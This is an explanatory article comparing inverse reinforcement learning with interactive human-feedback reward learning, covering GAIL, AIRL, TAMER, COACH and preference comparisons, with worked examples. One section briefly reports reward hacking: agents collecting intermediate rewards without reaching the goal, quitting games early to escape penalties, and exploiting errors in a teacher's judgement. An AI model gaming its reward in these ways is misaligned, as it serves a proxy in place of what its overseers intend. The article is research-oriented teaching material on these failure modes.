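# Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Human Feedback Compared as Ways to Train Agents

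## Two ways to teach an agent what to aim for

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and interactive reward learning are two ways to give an agent a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In both, a program infers the reward from what a teacher provides, and the agent trains on that reward. In IRL, the teacher provides demonstrations, which are recordings of the teacher performing the task. In interactive reward learning, the teacher watches the agent's own attempts during training and judges them, usually by rating them or saying which of two is better.

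The cart-pole task is simple enough to illustrate both methods. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a track, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. In IRL, a teacher steers the cart for a few minutes while a computer records the position of the cart and pole at every moment and the push that followed. A program then searches for a reward under which this steering would be good behaviour, and the agent practises until it collects as much of that reward as it can.

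With interactive feedback, the teacher judges the agent's behavior and never touches the controls. In a pole-balancing task, the agent begins by pushing more or less at random, and the pole falls over. The teacher watches two short clips of these failures and picks the one with the steadier pole. A program uses many such choices to fit a reward that ranks clips roughly as the teacher does. The agent trains on this reward while the teacher continues to compare clips, so later clips show better balancing and the teacher's later choices concern finer points.

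### The basic vocabulary

Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents a common software version of the task, which illustrates the terms needed for a comparison. The *state* is the agent's situation at a given step, here four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An *action* is what the agent can do, here push the cart left or right. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. After every action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number, which in cart-pole is +1 for every step, including the last.

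An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. In cart-pole, it starts with all four numbers close to zero. It ends in failure if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Otherwise, it ends at the *time limit* of 500 steps. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* labels the first ending "terminated" and the second "truncated". The software reports them separately because an agent that reaches the limit has not failed.

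The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual definition, in which each later reward counts for a little less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the return in cart-pole is the number of steps the agent survived, up to 500. With γ = 0.99, an episode of 500 steps has a return of about 99.3 and one of 200 steps has a return of about 86.6. An agent that drops the pole at step 200 therefore loses 60% of the undiscounted return but only about 13% of the discounted one, so a published return is hard to interpret without its discount. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over random starts and any other randomness in the task.

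Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues' *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), alternates between running the current policy to gather experience and updating it in several small steps, which make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Its objective gives no extra credit for moving an action's probability outside a set range in a single round (0.8 to 1.2 times its previous value in the best-performing setting), so one batch of experience cannot easily make the policy much worse. PPO works with any reward function, hand-written or learned, so an experimenter can compare teaching methods fairly by keeping the training algorithm the same and changing only where the reward comes from.

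### Why anyone would learn a reward

Cart-pole needs no teacher because its reward fits on one line of code. Researchers use such tasks because they can hide this *true reward* from the learner, train the agent on the *learned reward*, and then score the agent on the true one. They can even replace the teacher with a program that uses the true reward to answer. The drawback is that these tasks differ from the ones that motivate the research, whose rewards can't be written so simply.

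Driving is a standard example. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a driver balances several goals, and that it may be hard to write down exactly how to trade them off. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be computed from sensor readings such as camera pixels and joint angles, and it is unclear which function of them means "well scrambled". Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, go further, saying that in many real problems defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem.

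If a designer rewards only final success, the agent may almost never succeed by chance, so it has nothing to learn from. If the designer then adds smaller rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies success, the agent may learn to collect those instead of pursuing the goal. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that gathered intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to escape negative rewards. Learning the reward from a person avoids the hand-written formula, but Kaufmann and colleagues also note that an agent can learn to exploit errors in its teacher's judgement.

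If the teacher demonstrates the task, the obvious shortcut is to copy the demonstrations, which is called *behavioural cloning*. It treats each recorded pair of state and action as a training example and fits a policy that predicts the teacher's action from the state, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. Cloning doesn't learn or need a reward, and it needs no practice in the environment, whereas IRL must first find a reward and then train a policy on it.

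The extra work of inferring a reward may help an agent cope with change. If the cart is given a heavier pole, the pushes that balanced the old pole may come too late or too weakly. A cloned policy has learned only those pushes, but an agent with a reward for keeping the pole upright can practise again with the new pole and find new ones. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but note that demonstrations in a single environment only partly determine the reward. A reward inferred from them therefore carries over only to environments in which the undetermined part makes no difference.

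### Showing or judging, before training or during it

Ordinary IRL and interactive reward learning differ in the kind of data the teacher gives, and they also differ in when the teacher gives it. The two differences are easy to run together, because in the textbook versions they change together. Each can vary without the other:

| | Data arrive before training | Data arrive during training |
|---|---|---|
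| **Showing** | *Ordinary IRL.* The teacher steers the cart for a few episodes and goes home. | *IRL with further demonstrations.* The learner asks the teacher to steer again, from starting positions where it is still unsure of the reward. |
| **Judging** | *Offline comparisons.* The teacher compares stored clips of old attempts. | *Interactive reward learning.* The teacher compares clips of what the agent is doing now. |

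The columns differ only in when the teacher's data arrives. Some IRL algorithms refit the reward throughout training, but they belong in the left column because they refit it to the same recordings.

The top right cell is less familiar than its neighbours. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a learner that keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and requests each new demonstration from the starting square expected to reveal the most about them. They tested it in two small grid worlds, one of them a six-by-six grid with patches of mud, water and lava that carried unknown penalties. Its requests left less uncertainty about the reward than random requests did, and the resulting policies earned more reward. An older rule, which requests demonstrations from the square where the demonstrator's next action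 is hardest to predict, failed completely in the six-by-six grid. It settled on a "jail" square that nobody can leave, where all actions are equally good and a demonstration teaches nothing. A program generated all the demonstrations.

Villin and colleagues instead let the learner choose the physics of the environment in which the expert performs. This makes sense when changing an object's mass or friction costs much less than another hour of a skilled operator's time. Their method first cycles through the available environments, then requests demonstrations in those likely to yield the most information. It learned an equally transferable reward from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed.

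"During training" describes both systems slightly loosely. They request demonstrations to fill gaps in the learner's estimate of the reward rather than in response to the agent's mistakes, and Bajgar and colleagues derive a policy from that estimate only when they want to use or test it. Teaching by demonstration comes closest to interactive feedback in the problem posed in Amin, Jiang and Singh's *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where an agent acts for a person in one task after another, and the person gives a new demonstration each time the agent surprises them by acting worse than they would have.

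The bottom left cell holds judgements without interaction. *Beyond Reward* (2023) describes the strict form, in which the agent may not act in the environment at all during training. It gets a fixed set of recorded attempts, some possibly by poor or even random policies, and an annotator's judgements on pairs of them. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes a less strict form, in which the learner chooses which stored clips to ask about but cannot produce new ones. The same paper reports that on many standard offline datasets a trivial reward function was enough to train a good policy, so a high score on those datasets is hardly evidence that the learned reward was good.

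Christiano and colleagues ran a test that comes close to isolating the effect of when feedback is collected. In both conditions, agents learned from judgements rather than demonstrations, in the form of comparisons made by a program that consulted the true reward. The number of comparisons also stayed the same, at 700 for simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for Atari video games. Agents did much worse when all the comparisons were collected at the start of training instead of throughout it. As an agent improves, it reaches states that the early clips never showed, and a reward fitted to those clips captures only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. The test is somewhat harsh on early judgements, because the first clips come from an agent that can do almost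 nothing. A stored dataset with more varied behaviour might serve better.

A study that compares ordinary IRL with interactive feedback is therefore comparing diagonally opposite cells of the table, which differ in both the kind of teaching and when it is given. If the agent trained on judgements does better, the reason may be the judgements themselves, or that its teacher was still there when it began to make new kinds of mistake. Published arguments for feedback also mix the two. Kaufmann and colleagues list several advantages of interactive feedback over demonstrations, including that people find it much easier to give, that the teacher need not perform the task nearly optimally, and that the learner can ask well-chosen questions. The first two are advantages of judging. The third comes from having a teacher available during training, and the learner that Bajgar and colleagues built has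 it too.

Another drawback of interactive feedback is that it needs a person, or several taking turns, for as long as the agent is still changing. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites as part of IRL's appeal its ability to use data recorded during a task without intervening in the task. Someone who already has a thousand hours of recorded driving can start using IRL at once.

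### Where the two approaches come from

Stuart Russell posed the problem of IRL in a 1998 conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave three methods for extracting a reward from optimal behaviour. It also identified a problem the field has worked on since, which is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. Learning from judgements developed separately. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, in which a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict these signals. They argued that people can judge some tasks that they can't demonstrate, such as flying a simulated helicopter. A TAMER agent picks the action it expects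 the trainer to approve of most, rather than maximizing a return, because the trainer has already taken long-term effects into account. Two groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined this idea with deep neural networks, fitting a reward to comparisons of clips one or two seconds long while training the policy on it. Most of the later literature calls this family of methods reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

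The choice between the approaches remains unsettled partly because they have separate histories. Each approach is covered by its own surveys. Kaufmann and colleagues leave out pure IRL because its demonstrations do not arrive interactively, and they classify Arora and Doshi's survey as not covering interactive, online learning.

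## Learning a reward from demonstrations, step by step

Most IRL methods run some version of the same loop:

1. The teacher, whom the IRL literature calls the *expert*, records demonstrations.
2. The program guesses a reward function.
3. It trains a policy on that reward.
4. It runs the policy and compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations.
5. It adjusts the reward to favour whatever the expert does more often than the policy.
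6. It returns to step 3, and stops once the remaining difference is small.

The expert takes part only in step 1. The methods differ mainly in what they compare in step 4 and in how much training they do in step 3 before changing the reward again.

### Feature matching

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng compared behaviour through *features*, which are numbers that a designer chooses to describe a state. In their driving simulator, 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. The expected return of a policy then depends only on its *feature expectations* μ, the discounted total of each feature over an episode:

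μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

expected return = w · μ(π)

If a policy's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length 1 or less. The learner can therefore come close to the expert's return without finding the right weights. For example, a car that spends as much time in each lane as the expert, and comes as close to other cars, must get about the same return as long as the features capture everything the expert cares about.

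The algorithm starts with a collection containing one random policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, trains an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. Once the widest margin falls below ε, for any weights there is at least one policy in the collection that does nearly as well as the expert, so the algorithm returns the whole collection. The designer can watch the policies and pick one, or a program can pick one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that reproduce the expert's feature expectations.

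One of the two researchers drove the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including a careful one and a "nasty" one, which meant hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, the learned policies visibly reproduced every style. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the careful style and +0.234 for the nasty one. Nobody had defined a true reward for these styles, so the policies could not be scored.

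Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations are enough, but the bound is very loose. With 64 features, it takes about 100,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the agent's return falls short of the expert's by at most a tenth of the largest possible return. In their grid-world test, which also had 64 features, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance.

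### Maximum-entropy IRL

Real experts are inconsistent, and then no single optimal policy reproduces their average behaviour. A mixture of policies can, but many different mixtures fit equally well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this ambiguity with a probability model. In an environment without randomness, it gives each path through the task the probability

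P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) is the total of each feature along the path, and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the expert's average feature counts, so it adds no preference between paths beyond what the counts require.

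Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, has a simple form:

gradient = expert's average feature counts − policy's expected feature counts

Suppose a robot has to cross a park, either by the road or over the grass. Of ten demonstrations, eight take the road and two cross the grass. A single feature is 1 for the road and 0 for the grass, so P(road) = e^w / (e^w + 1), and the gradient is 0.8 − P(road). At w = 0, the model takes each route half the time. The gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is positive, so the program raises w. After a step to w = 0.3, P(road) is 0.57 and the gradient is 0.23. The gradient reaches zero when P(road) = 0.8, which requires e^w = 4, or w = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

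The two grass crossings are consistent with the model, and they determine how large w is. If all ten demonstrations had taken the road, the gradient would stay positive at every finite w and the weight would grow without limit, unless the designer added a penalty on large weights. With only ten demonstrations, changing one crossing shifts w considerably. Seven road crossings would give w = 0.85, and nine would give 2.20. An agent that maximizes the learned reward takes the road every time, so reproducing the eight-to-two split requires a policy that keeps some randomness, as the model does.

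Real tasks have too many possible paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the probability of each action in each state, then forwards to calculate how often the policy is expected to visit each state. This requires a map of the environment, which they had. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh and fitted weights for features such as road type, speed and turns. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.7% for the best rival IRL model and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. The lead over the rival is small but statistically significant. The study tested how well the model predicts drivers' routes rather than how well an agent drives.

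### Adversarial methods: GAIL and AIRL

Both methods so far depend on hand-chosen features, and both solve a complete planning or reinforcement learning problem each time the weights change. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoided both with a method known as GAIL. It trains a classifier, a neural network that receives a state and an action and outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the expert and not from the agent. (Ho and Ermon's own formulas use D for the opposite probability, a common source of confusion in code.) Each round has three steps:

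1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust the classifier slightly, so that it better separates these records from the demonstrations.
3. Adjust the policy slightly, with −log(1 − D) as its reward, so that it does more of what the classifier takes for expert behaviour.

The policy never trains to completion on any one reward. For step 3, Ho and Ermon used a predecessor of PPO that also limits how much each update can change the policy.

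"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, including cart-pole. The experts were policies trained on the true reward. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60% of expert performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching movement. Although GAIL generally needed few demonstrations, it needed about as much practice in the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

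AIRL, from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keeps GAIL's loop but gives the classifier a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The program can compute it directly, so the only thing left to learn is the function f. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since D/(1 − D) = exp(f)/π(a|s), this equals

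reward = f − log π(a|s)

The second term pays the agent more for actions it rarely takes, which keeps the policy from settling on a single action too soon.

The table shows the effect of the fixed form in the park example. It gives the values for the best possible classifier, first when the policy takes the road half the time and then when it matches the expert.

| Policy's share of road crossings | Route | D | GAIL reward | AIRL reward | f alone |
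|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Road | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.47 | −0.22 |
| 50% | Grass | 0.29 | 0.34 | −0.92 | −1.61 |
| 80% | Road | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 80% | Grass | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | −1.61 |

At first, both methods give the road a higher reward, so the policy shifts towards it. Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier does no better than chance, and each method rewards the two routes equally. But f still differs between the routes by ln 4, or about 1.39, which is the weight that maximum-entropy IRL found. AIRL separates the part of the reward that fades as the policy improves from the part that describes the expert. In tasks with many steps, f settles at these values only as the agent comes to visit the same states as the expert.

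The difference hardly matters for plain imitation. Fu and colleagues found that AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well when given 50 demonstrations on each of four simulated tasks.

### When the learned reward can train a new agent

A GAIL classifier can't serve as a reward for a new agent. At the end of successful training it outputs 0.5 everywhere, and before that it distinguishes the expert's behavior from that of one particular half-trained policy.

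AIRL's f is more useful, but in its basic form it also fails when the environment changes. At the optimum, f measures how much an action gains or loses in the environment where the expert recorded the demonstrations. If the expert always went left around a wall, f rewards going left, even after someone has moved the wall and blocked that side. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

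Here s′ is the next state. The h terms together form a *shaping term*. Each step adds h(s′) and the next step subtracts it (after discounting), so their total over an episode depends only on where the episode starts and ends, and the best policy stays the same. Ideally, h captures how promising each state is under the current physics, and g captures only the goal.

Fu and colleagues proved that this works if the true reward depends only on the state, g receives only the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are sufficiently connected. Under these conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but it can matter if the agent's behaviour determines when an episode ends. They also proved a converse result, that a reward must depend only on the state if it gives the right behaviour under all possible dynamics.

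"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested reuse by freezing the learned reward, changing the environment and training a new policy from scratch. In a maze with a moved wall, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. When two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" were disabled, a new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl. It scored 130 on the true reward, far below the 315 scored by a policy trained on the true reward itself. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact ant scored −59. These results are averages over five runs, and the demonstrations came from trained policies.

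Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On a simulated running task with no change of environment, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840. A function of the state alone cannot express some rewards, such as those that include a penalty for effort.

Feature weights from maximum-entropy IRL can also be reused in a new setting, as long as the features mean the same thing there. The taxi model used a single set of weights for trips to different destinations, because drivers mind a left turn about as much on the way to the airport as on the way home.

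### Choosing the demonstrations

More demonstrations reduce sampling error, as the park example showed, but recordings of the same skilled behaviour may never show how to recover from a mistake. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) measured this for behavioural cloning in a two-player table game, in which magnets under the board move the players' pegs. Increasing the data from 80,000 to 5 million recorded steps made the clone much better at predicting the expert's actions, but its results in play didn't improve. Adversarial methods are less exposed to this problem, because the agent practises and the classifier scores the states that the agent's mistakes lead to. These methods are also most worth the extra effort when demonstrations are few. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2024) compared six imitation methods, giving each the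 same tuning budget. An updated GAIL did well at every number of demonstrations, but cloning was a strong competitor when data were more plentiful.

The best design also depends on who demonstrates. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained over 500,000 agents to compare design choices. AIRL's reward formula worked best when trained policies gave the demonstrations. When humans gave them, GAIL's formula worked best, and the classifier needed to be smaller and more strongly regularized. The team had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, so these settings may not generalize. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about most findings in this field, which rely on demonstrations from artificial experts.

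### A classifier that wins too early

At the start of training the agent behaves nothing like the expert, so a strong classifier soon separates them perfectly. D is then close to 0 for everything the agent does, so GAIL's reward is also close to 0, and a slightly better action gets no more reward than a bad one. Wrongly high scores also cause problems. A pair with D = 0.999 gets a GAIL reward of 6.9, ten times the reward at D = 0.5. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes how a classifier that gives such scores to poor behaviour early in training causes reward spikes and unstable updates.

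The usual remedy is to constrain the classifier. Orsini and colleagues found that *spectral normalization*, which limits how sharply the classifier's output can change with its input, worked best overall. Standard methods such as dropout and weight decay did nearly as well, and the easier tasks needed none of these methods. Without any constraint inside the network, the classifier did best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lai, Wang and colleagues) instead builds the classifier from a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to obtain a smoother reward.

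Ho and Ermon recommended starting the agent from a cloned policy, which should avoid the early mismatch. When Orsini and colleagues tried this, the final gain was very small. The cloned policy usually deteriorated quickly because its first updates relied on untrained networks. *FAIL* (2026), which applies adversarial imitation to image generation, addresses this by initially freezing the policy while the classifier trains.

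Holding the classifier back too much can also cause problems. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training language models, warns that an undertrained classifier gives a noisy reward that the policy can exploit. Its method updates the classifier several times for each policy update, trains it on stored examples from earlier rounds, and caps the rewards.

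An accuracy near 50% can therefore mean either that the agent has become indistinguishable from the expert or that the classifier has learned very little. In Sohm and colleagues' table game, GAIL's classifier had an accuracy of 55–60%, which looked healthy, yet the agent stayed near the centre of the board and played badly. When the researchers varied only the distance between peg and ball, the classifier's output, D, moved only between 0.50 and 0.52, giving the agent almost no signal. The expert never moved faster than 0.2 metres per second in either direction, while the trained agent commanded 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. A simple speed threshold would have told them apart nearly every time, so the low accuracy can't have meant good imitation. The agent's behaviour, or the true reward where one exists, is a better check.

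### Turning the classifier's output into a reward

Even with a well-trained classifier, we must still choose how to convert its output into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that researchers have neglected this step. They write each conversion rule as a function of ℓ = log D − log(1 − D), where ℓ is negative for behaviour more typical of the agent, zero for behaviour equally likely from either, and positive for behaviour more typical of the expert. The table compares the rules used by GAIL, AIRL and another published method, FAIRL, with one that Chirra and colleagues discovered by having a language model propose and recombine formulas.

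| Rule | Formula | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| AIRL | ℓ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ · e^ℓ | 0.27 | 0 | −14.8 |
| Discovered | ½ · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh ℓ + 1) | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

In their experiments, almost random behaviour typically produced values of ℓ near −2. At that level, GAIL still gives 18% of the reward it gives at ℓ = 0, while the discovered rule gives less than 1% of its own ℓ = 0 reward. The discovered rule also stays between 0 and 1, whereas FAIRL's exponential produces very large penalties, which probably explains why FAIRL did badly both here and in Orsini and colleagues' study.

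The search tried 200 formulas on a simplified Space Invaders, and the best one earned a return 12.5% higher than GAIL's. This new rule then beat all three older rules on two other small video games. On simulated robots, it had the best mean score but a slightly lower median than AIRL. Its advantage depends on the set-up. Across five ways of restraining the classifier, it beat GAIL in three and lost in two, one of which was no restraint at all. It also has no theoretical guarantee, and all the demonstrations came from trained policies. The rule is a promising default, but the classifier still needs tuning.

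### Training that oscillates

The park example also shows how training can oscillate. Suppose the policy starts at 50% road and switches to the road completely because it has the higher reward. Now only the expert crosses the grass, so the classifier gives the grass a D close to 1 and a huge reward. The policy then switches to the grass, which leaves only the expert on the road, and the cycle starts again. Each time, the policy passes through the correct 80% road without settling there. On a training curve, the return repeatedly rises and collapses, and the classifier's accuracy swings with it.

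Small policy updates prevent the worst of this, which is why GAIL and its successors use training algorithms that limit each update. Rewarding some randomness in the policy also helps, because if the policy still crosses the grass now and then, crossing it is never a sure sign of the expert. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give such measures more theoretical support. Their algorithm penalizes both large changes to the policy and large rewards, and they proved a bound on its shortfall against the expert that shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, for K practice episodes and N demonstrations. Doubling both therefore halves the bound, whereas ordinary sampling error would fall by only about 30%. The bound applies to a shortfall that includes the penalties, with their strengths held fixed, so practitioners can't use it to choose those strengths.

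## Learning a reward from interactive feedback, step by step

The simplest interactive feedback is a rating. The teacher watches the agent and presses one button for good behaviour and another for bad. The program receives the presses as numbers, such as +1 and −1, with long gaps between them. TAMER and COACH, two well-known methods, interpret these numbers differently, which starts to matter when the agent improves and its teacher praises it less.

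### Ratings as approval: TAMER

TAMER treats a rating as a label on what the agent has just done. It fits a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the rating the teacher would give to action a in state s, and repeats four steps:

1. Take the action with the highest Ĥ in the current state.
2. Check whether the teacher has given a rating h since the last step. If not, leave Ĥ unchanged and return to step 1.
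3. If so, calculate the error, h − Ĥ(s, a).
4. Adjust Ĥ to shrink the error, and return to step 1.

Silence doesn't count as a rating of zero, because the teacher may have looked away or may already be satisfied. The agent also never tries actions at random. Knox and Stone found random exploration unnecessary in their tasks, because if the teacher keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted approval eventually falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This reasoning fails when the teacher doesn't know about a good action. In the first test of the method, reported in *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), an agent trained by people cleared more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned alone.

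People need time to react, and a fast agent has taken several more actions by the time a rating arrives. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, which replaces TAMER's simple linear model with a neural network, handle this by spreading each rating over recent actions:

loss = weight × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

The weight is the assumed probability that the trainer was rating this particular action. In the Atari game Bowling, spreading the weight evenly over roughly the last four seconds worked better than concentrating it on shorter delays, probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell. Trainers gave a rating only about once every 25 steps, so the program stored all the ratings and kept learning from them while it waited for new ones. Before any training by people, it had learned to compress the 51,200 pixels of its input into 100 numbers, which left far less to learn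 from the ratings.

Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER agent for 15 minutes, and six of the agents then bowled better than their trainers. The original linear TAMER learned nothing useful from the same pixels. The result supports the claim that people can judge a task better than they can perform it, although Warnell and colleagues tested only one game.

### Ratings relative to current behaviour: COACH

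TAMER assumes that an action in a given state deserves the same rating however the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption with online participants who trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two episodes, it walked badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third episode, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. Participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

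| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step earned praise when it was an improvement and criticism when it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model a rating as an estimate of the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would do on average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

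Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from state s. The dog study fits this model only roughly. When a dog has always taken the acceptable route, taking it again has zero advantage, but participants rated that step clearly below zero. They may have been comparing it with the best route as well as with the dog's habits.

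Under the advantage model, a teacher should praise a good action less as the agent learns to choose it. Suppose a good action leads to a return of 10 and a bad one to 0. If the agent picks the good action half the time, its expected return V is 5, so the good action has an advantage of +5. When the agent picks it 90% of the time, the advantage falls to +1, and at 99% it is only +0.1.

COACH uses these numbers to change the policy directly:

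change in policy = step size × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

The rating is f, and the last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. Any praise makes an action more likely, and any criticism less likely. If the ratings equal the true advantages, this is a standard training rule that converges to a local optimum. Real teachers can only approximate the advantages, because they have to guess the agent's policy by watching it.

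TAMER can go wrong when praise becomes weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay by giving it a rapid burst of rewards, which added up to a large rating, and then taught it to drive forward. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. To see why, suppose TAMER predicted a rating of 4 for staying and 3 for driving. A single +1 is lower than the predicted 4, so the update might lower the prediction for staying to 2.5, which is below the prediction for driving. Under COACH, the same +1 would have made staying more likely.

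TAMER ignores silence, so it can cope when praise becomes rarer but not when it becomes weaker. In practice, teachers give fewer ratings as the agent improves. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues saw this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), when they trained agents in Minecraft with Deep TAMER and with Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH. Both methods learned to walk to a target. On a harder task, patrolling the edge of a room, Deep COACH sometimes forgot what it had learned but usually recovered, whereas Deep TAMER in some runs forgot and never recovered. Two of the researchers did all the training, and MacGlashan and colleagues' robot also had one of its designers as a teacher, so these comparisons are weak evidence about ordinary users.

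COACH is a poor counterpart to IRL because it never learns a reward, so the agent has nothing to train on once the teacher leaves. TAMER keeps a model of the teacher's approval, but the model scores single actions, and those scores aren't meant to be added up into a return. The feedback method closest to IRL learns from comparisons.

### The comparison loop

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. A comparison also has no scale that can drift. A teacher whose standards have risen may give a lower score to a clip that once impressed them, but can still say which of two clips is better. The method works as follows:

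1. Run the current policy and record what the agent does.
2. Cut the recordings into short segments, or clips.
3. Choose pairs of clips.
4. Show each pair to the teacher, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
5. Fit the reward to the answers collected so far.
6. Train the policy on this reward.
7. Return to step 1.

The steps run at the same time. The agent keeps practising on the latest reward while the teacher answers and another process refits the reward. Because the reward keeps changing, Christiano and colleagues used training algorithms that tolerate this, and rescaled the reward to keep its spread constant.

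Fitting the reward requires an assumption about how answers depend on it. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies one:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) is the sum of the learned reward over clip A, here undiscounted. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' sums. If A's sum is higher by 1, the predicted probability that the teacher chooses A is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win.

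The program then adjusts the reward to minimize the *cross-entropy loss*, summed over all answered pairs:

loss = −Σ [μ · log P(A preferred) + (1 − μ) · log P(B preferred)]

Here μ is 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if they chose B, and ½ for a tie. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell". A predicted probability of 73% for the clip the teacher chose adds 0.31 to the loss, while 27% adds 1.31, so confident mistakes add the most.

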